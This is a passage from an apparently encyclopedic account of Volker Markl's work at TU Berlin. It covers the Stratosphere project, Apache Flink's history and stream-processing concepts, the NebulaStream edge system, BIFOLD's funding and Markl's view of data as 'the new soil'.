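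Four months later, Markl told the ACM that progressive optimization was still highly relevant. Systems for continuous data, such as his group's NebulaStream, run queries for so long that a plan chosen at the start may stop being the best one.

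## Berlin: Apache Flink, NebulaStream and BIFOLD

When Markl founded his group at TU Berlin in 2008, many datasets had grown too large for a single computer to analyse. Google had described one solution, MapReduce, in 2004. A programmer wrote one function to process each record and another to combine the results, and the system ran both on many machines at once. The functions could contain any code, but MapReduce had no query optimizer to find a more efficient execution plan. According to BIFOLD's *Apache Flink honored with the 2023 ACM SIGMOD Systems Award* (2023), Markl's idea was a massively parallel system that would run users' own functions and use methods from databases.

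### Stratosphere

In 2009 Markl and colleagues from TU Berlin, Humboldt University and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam asked the German Research Foundation (DFG) to fund the idea under the name Stratosphere. The DFG funded the project from 2010 to 2019, with Markl as spokesperson. The DFG lists eleven subprojects under five professors. Odej Kao led the work on the runtime system, which spreads a program over many machines. Felix Naumann worked mainly on cleaning data, Ulf Leser on extracting information from text, and Johann-Christoph Freytag on re-optimizing queries as they ran. Markl led three subprojects: the programming model and its optimization, programs that repeat the same steps many times, and coordination. The researchers planned to test the system on climate simulations, linked open data and life science texts, and to release it as open source.

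BIFOLD's account of Flink begins with Markl's plans from 2008, while re:publica's talk page *Stephan Ewen* traces Flink to a prototype that three doctoral students at TU Berlin developed in 2009. The two accounts are compatible, since a professor can set the direction and raise the money while students write the code.

By the end of 2013 those students were about to leave, which is often when development of academic software stops. Hueske (2018), in *Apache Flink's Journey from Academia into the ASF*, recalls that the developers didn't want to abandon the system and wanted to find similar work in Berlin. In April 2014 they brought the code to the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit that acts as the legal entity for open-source projects. They had to change the name because of trademark problems and chose Flink, German for "nimble". In December it became a top-level Apache project,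 with Stephan Ewen as its first vice president.

The developers originally planned for batch processing, which works on stored data. They added a programming interface and runtime for streams in 2014, when new committers (people with the right to change the code) joined from Stockholm, Budapest and TU Berlin. A year later they chose to specialise in stream processing. Flink's rivals in batch processing included Spark, and some had more than ten times its funding. Hueske thought a small team couldn't win by being somewhat better at the same thing. He also considered existing tools for streams inadequate and Flink unusually well suited to the task.

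### One engine for streams and stored data

In *NebulaStream*, a keynote at the ICDE conference in Montréal, Markl (2026) described batch and stream processing as mirror images. Batch processing runs changing queries over fixed data, while stream processing runs a fixed query over data that keep arriving.

If the online shop wants its revenue for every five minutes, Flink keeps a running total for each five-minute window and adds each order to the window in which the customer placed it.

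| Arrival | Time placed | Amount | Total, 12:00–12:05 | Total, 12:05–12:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12:01 | €20 | €20 | €0 |
| 2nd | 12:03 | €50 | €70 | €0 |
| 3rd | 12:06 | €10 | €70 | €10 |
| 4th | 12:04 | €30 | €100 | €10 |

The fourth order arrived late because the customer's phone had lost its connection. If Flink had closed the first window when it received the 12:06 order, it would have reported €70 instead of €100. The programmer can allow for delays of, say, three minutes, and Flink then keeps the window open until it receives an order from 12:08 or later. A longer allowance includes more late orders but delays every result.

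The shop can run the same query on last year's orders. Flink treats the stored file as a stream that ends. No late order can arrive after the end of the file, so Flink can then close every window. A finite input also lets it use methods that need all the data, such as a complete sort. Flink had its own cost-based query optimizer from its early days, as the Apache Software Foundation (2015) noted when it announced Flink as a new top-level project.

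A program that runs for months also has to keep working when machines fail. Flink regularly saves a snapshot of its running totals and its position in the input. If it takes a snapshot after the second order and a machine fails after the third, it restores the totals of €70 and €0 and reads the third order again. Without the saved position, it might miss an order or count one twice.

### Users and the sale to Alibaba

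Six of the developers founded data Artisans in 2014 to promote Flink and build a business on it. Silicon Canals' *Alibaba snaps up German big data startup data Artisans for €90M* names them as Aljoscha Krettek, Fabian Hueske, Kostas Tzoumas, Robert Metzger, Stephan Ewen and Ufuk Celebi. BIFOLD's profile of Markl says he has "co-founded and advised" start-ups including data Artisans, but doesn't specify his role at each. Since he isn't among the six founders, he was most likely an adviser there.

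ResearchGate, a network for scientists, was running Flink in production by January 2015, while Spotify and Amadeus were still experimenting with it. Hueske dates Flink's turning point to late 2016 and names Alibaba, Netflix and Uber as the breakthrough users. Employees of companies that relied on Flink then began to improve its code.

Alibaba bought data Artisans in a deal announced on 8 January 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba acquires stream processing startup data Artisans for $103M* (2019). Press reports put the price at 90 million euros, about 103 million dollars. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Buys German Data Analytics Startup* (2019) reports that an Alibaba spokeswoman declined to comment on the price. The purchase gave Alibaba, one of Flink's biggest users, expertise in software it already depended on.

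### Credit for Flink

Flink had more than 70 contributors in January 2015, more than 400 in 2018 and more than 1,600 by February 2026. Two figures from the years between 2018 and 2026 are hard to reconcile. Markl told the ACM in October 2022 that there were more than 800 contributors, but less than nine months later *SIGMOD Systems Award for Apache Flink* (Ruan, 2023) gave a figure of over 1,400. Probably one figure was out of date, or the contributors were counted differently.

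Growth on this scale shows that Flink long ago stopped depending on its Berlin founders, but it is a poor measure of use. The contributor count includes anyone who corrected one line and omits companies that run Flink every day without changing the code. Markl's slides also put the number of companies using Flink at more than 100, which is probably too low because anyone can run free software without telling its developers.

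Neither these numbers nor Flink's most important prize can establish how much of Flink is due to Markl. In 2023, SIGMOD, the ACM's group for data management, gave its Systems Award to Flink, which it said "greatly expanded the use of stream data-processing". SIGMOD's *Awards* (2023) lists about 100 recipients, including Markl, and describes them as a selection of the project's committers. A recipient's page at Boston University (2023) lists 15 names, including Markl's, plus the Flink community. BIFOLD's report from the conference instead presented the award as recognition of Markl's "pivotal contributions".

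SIGMOD's wording gives no basis for ranking Markl above the others. It also praises Flink for stream processing, which wasn't part of the 2008 plan; the developers added it in 2014. Markl's role is better documented for the years before 2014, when he conceived the batch system, led the research unit and obtained the DFG funding.

### NebulaStream

Flink runs in data centres, so the data must first be sent there. That can be a problem for a train with a patchy connection or a factory with dozens of video cameras. NebulaStream, which Markl's group first presented in 2020, runs parts of a query on the sensors and on small computers near them, and the rest in the data centre. Steffen Zeuch leads the project and designed the system's architecture.

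An example query from Markl's keynote watches for signs of shock in an intensive-care patient:

1. Every quarter of a second, pair the latest image from a thermal camera with one from an ordinary camera.
2. Find the face in the ordinary image, read the highest temperature in the same part of the thermal image, and continue only if it is below 34 °C.
3. Divide the patient's heart rate by the systolic blood pressure, and continue only if the result is above 1. A heart rate of 120 and a pressure of 90 give 1.33.
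4. Send an alert if both conditions hold within the same second.

If a computer at the bedside does the first two steps, it can send a single temperature instead of the video. But such a computer has far less memory and processing power than a data centre. Schubert, Schwerdtfeger and colleagues (2026) argue that engines built for the cloud use too much of both for small devices. NebulaStream therefore translates each query into code for the processor that will run it.

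NebulaStream is running live in a clinical study at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. The Belgian railway company SNCB has tried it at its headquarters, and a demonstration for car factories uses it to look for faults in video. Markl places the system between levels 6 and 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly where a prototype moves from a realistic setting to actual operation. The hospital study is the most demanding of the trials, but running the system there doesn't yet show that its alerts help patients.

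From May 2022, outsiders could sign up for a closed test version of NebulaStream. On 3 July 2025, BIFOLD announced in *NebulaStream Goes Open Source* that the code was freely available under the Apache 2.0 licence. By May 2026 the code ran to more than 200,000 lines, and 22 people had worked on it in the previous month. It had 90 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Markl has said that the group hopes to repeat Flink's success with NebulaStream, but the number of stars suggests that it has attracted little public interest so far.

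### Plans that have to change

Markl argues for progressive optimization in NebulaStream because its queries run for a long time. Suppose a query checks a million sensor readings and keeps those with both a high temperature and strong vibration. In winter, 1 percent of readings pass the temperature test and 50 percent pass the vibration test. Testing temperature first takes 1 million + 10,000 = 1.01 million checks, while testing vibration first takes 1.5 million. In a heatwave, 90 percent of readings pass the temperature test, so testing temperature first takes 1.9 million checks, while testing vibration first still takes 1.5 million. A query that started in winter and kept its original plan would then make 400,000 more checks than necessary.

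Changing a query's plan while it runs is harder in a streaming system than it was in DB2, which could switch plans before sending the user any rows. A continuous query is already delivering results, and its running totals have to move to the new plan intact. Markl told the ACM that such systems require re-planning as workloads change, and three and a half years later, in May 2026, he still listed it among NebulaStream's upcoming features.

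The group has made more progress on a related problem, deciding where each step of a query should run. Devices move, lose their connection or run out of power, and users keep adding and removing queries. Any of these changes can make an earlier placement inefficient or impossible, but working out every placement again takes a lot of computation. *Incremental Stream Query Placement in Massively Distributed and Volatile Infrastructures* (Chaudhary, Beedkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that identifies the affected steps and moves only those. If the computer in one train carriage fails, the steps in the other carriages can stay where they are. In the team's tests, this reduced the optimization work by a factor of about ten.

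The paper won the best-paper award at ICDE 2025. Its co-author Jeyhun Karimov works at Ververica, which was called data Artisans until 2019. A follow-up paper, *Incremental Stream Query Deployment under Continuous Infrastructure Changes in the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (Chaudhary, Lang and colleagues, 2025), also dealt with the running totals. Its method moves a step's stored state along with the step, and deployed changed queries up to 7.5 times faster than existing methods.

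The best paper at DEBS 2026, a conference on distributed and event-based systems, also addressed how devices exchange data. A device can send every reading to the next computer or send one only on request. For example, a query might have to report the temperature at each smoke alarm to a data centre, with a smoke detector that sends ten alarms an hour and a thermometer that takes 3,600 readings in that time.

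| Where the system matches alarms with readings | How the data travel | Messages per hour |
|---|---|---|
| At the thermometer | 10 alarms in, 10 results out | 20 |
| In the data centre, pushing everything | 10 alarms, 3,600 readings | 3,610 |
| In the data centre, asking for readings | 10 alarms, 10 requests, 10 readings | 30 |

With requests, the data centre needs only ten more messages than the thermometer, and may be the better choice if the thermometer's processor is slow. A planner that chooses the place first, assuming that devices push everything, will rule out the data centre. The winning paper's planner, KRAKEN, compares places under both kinds of exchange before choosing one, and weighs the amount of data against the delay. According to BIFOLD's *DEBS 2026 Best Paper Award*, it cut the number of data items sent by a factor of up to 11, and also reduced delay and planning time.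 Ariane Ziehn and her co-authors, including Zeuch and Markl, measured this on artificial networks and workloads, so the gain on a real railway or in a hospital could be quite different.

### From projects to a permanent institute

Stratosphere, the Berlin Big Data Center (2014) and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning (2018) all depended on fixed-term grants. The two centers merged into BIFOLD in 2020. On 1 July 2022 BIFOLD announced that it had moved from project funding to permanent funding from the federal government and the state of Berlin. It described the new funding as "multi-million" and planned to become a joint institute of several universities through a partnership with the Charité.

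Markl told the ACM later that year that BIFOLD was the largest of Germany's permanently funded AI centres, but he didn't say whether he meant by budget or by staff. The slides for his 2026 keynote list 26 people on his NebulaStream team, with 20 at TU Berlin, five at the Charité and one at the Université libre de Bruxelles.

Permanent funding addresses the problem that nearly ended Stratosphere in 2013. Doctoral students still leave when they finish, but an institute with a lasting budget can offer some researchers a career, and Markl mentioned postdoctoral posts with a possible path to tenure. But Flink complicates the case for permanent funding. Its developers left the university because their contracts were ending, and the company they founded did much to make the software successful.

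### "The new soil, and not the new oil"

In the same interview Markl called data a factor of production, like land, and objected to the popular comparison with oil. He prefers to speak of "the new soil, and not the new oil". Oil can be burned only once, whereas many people can use the same data repeatedly. Just as soil needs water and fertilizer before it yields a harvest, data become valuable only after people have cleaned them, combined them with other data and analysed them.

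From this he concludes that Europe needs a shared infrastructure for data, programs and computing power. Owners could give these away as open data or open source, share them within a group, or sell them. Markl thinks building this infrastructure would take research, common standards, new laws and new companies, along with closer cooperation between database and machine-learning researchers.

The comparison with soil works well for the labour that data require, which Markl's own discipline supplies. It works less well for sharing, because two farmers can't plant different crops in the same field. The case for a common infrastructure depends on many people being able to use the same data at once. Even so, that doesn't give owners a reason to share. A company may lose its advantage if competitors can use its data, and a hospital has to protect its patients. Markl's proposal allows for the first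 problem by letting owners sell access, but the soil comparison helps little with either.

At the end of the interview, on 18 October 2022, Markl said he was confident that Germany and Europe were "taking the right steps to retain a leading role" in AI and big data. This was six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the remark doesn't show what he thought of later developments.

On 7 February 2025, Markl appeared on a panel at TU Berlin before 1,200 guests with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Nicole Büttner, the founder of an AI company; and Fatma Deniz, TU Berlin's vice-president for digitalization. At the event, OpenAI and BIFOLD announced a research partnership. In BIFOLD's *The Age of AI* (2025), Markl welcomed the partnership and said he hoped for more efficient algorithms and more explainable, secure and robust AI.

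A pseudonymous blogger, magi, complained in *panel discussion* that everyone on the panel was "extremely uncritical" of AI. This is one viewer's diary entry, and it doesn't address Markl's argument about data. The partnership raises a more substantial question about that argument. It began by giving BIFOLD's scientists credits for o3-mini, a model OpenAI runs on its own terms. Researchers can learn a good deal from such access, but it leaves them dependent on an American company for the kind of resource Markl had wanted Europe to share.
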